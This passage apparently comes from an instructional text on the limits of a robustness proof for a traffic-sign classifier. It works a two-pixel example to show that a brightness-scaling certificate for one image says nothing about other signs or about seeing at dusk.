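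It would be false to tell passengers that the proof shows the car can see at dusk. The proof covers only changes that multiply all pixels by the same factor, so it does not apply when a longer exposure blurs the picture or headlights brighten part of it. Seeing at dusk also includes seeing pedestrians, which a sign classifier does not detect.

The two-pixel classifier from the first section, whose margin for "stop" is x₁ − 2·x₂ + 0.2, illustrates the engineer's error. The picture (0.7, 0.3) keeps its label for every factor from 0.8 to 1.2. The classifier also labels the picture (0.5, 0.34) "stop", with a margin of 0.02. At a factor of 1.2, that picture becomes (0.6, 0.408), the margin falls to −0.016 and the label changes. The certificate for the first picture is correct, but it does not apply to the second.

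The assessor's message is false because the proof covers every brightness in the range for one sign, not for every sign. The range contains infinitely many brightness settings, which makes the proof sound like a great deal of evidence. But even if that sign were a random draw, a single success would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95% among other signs.
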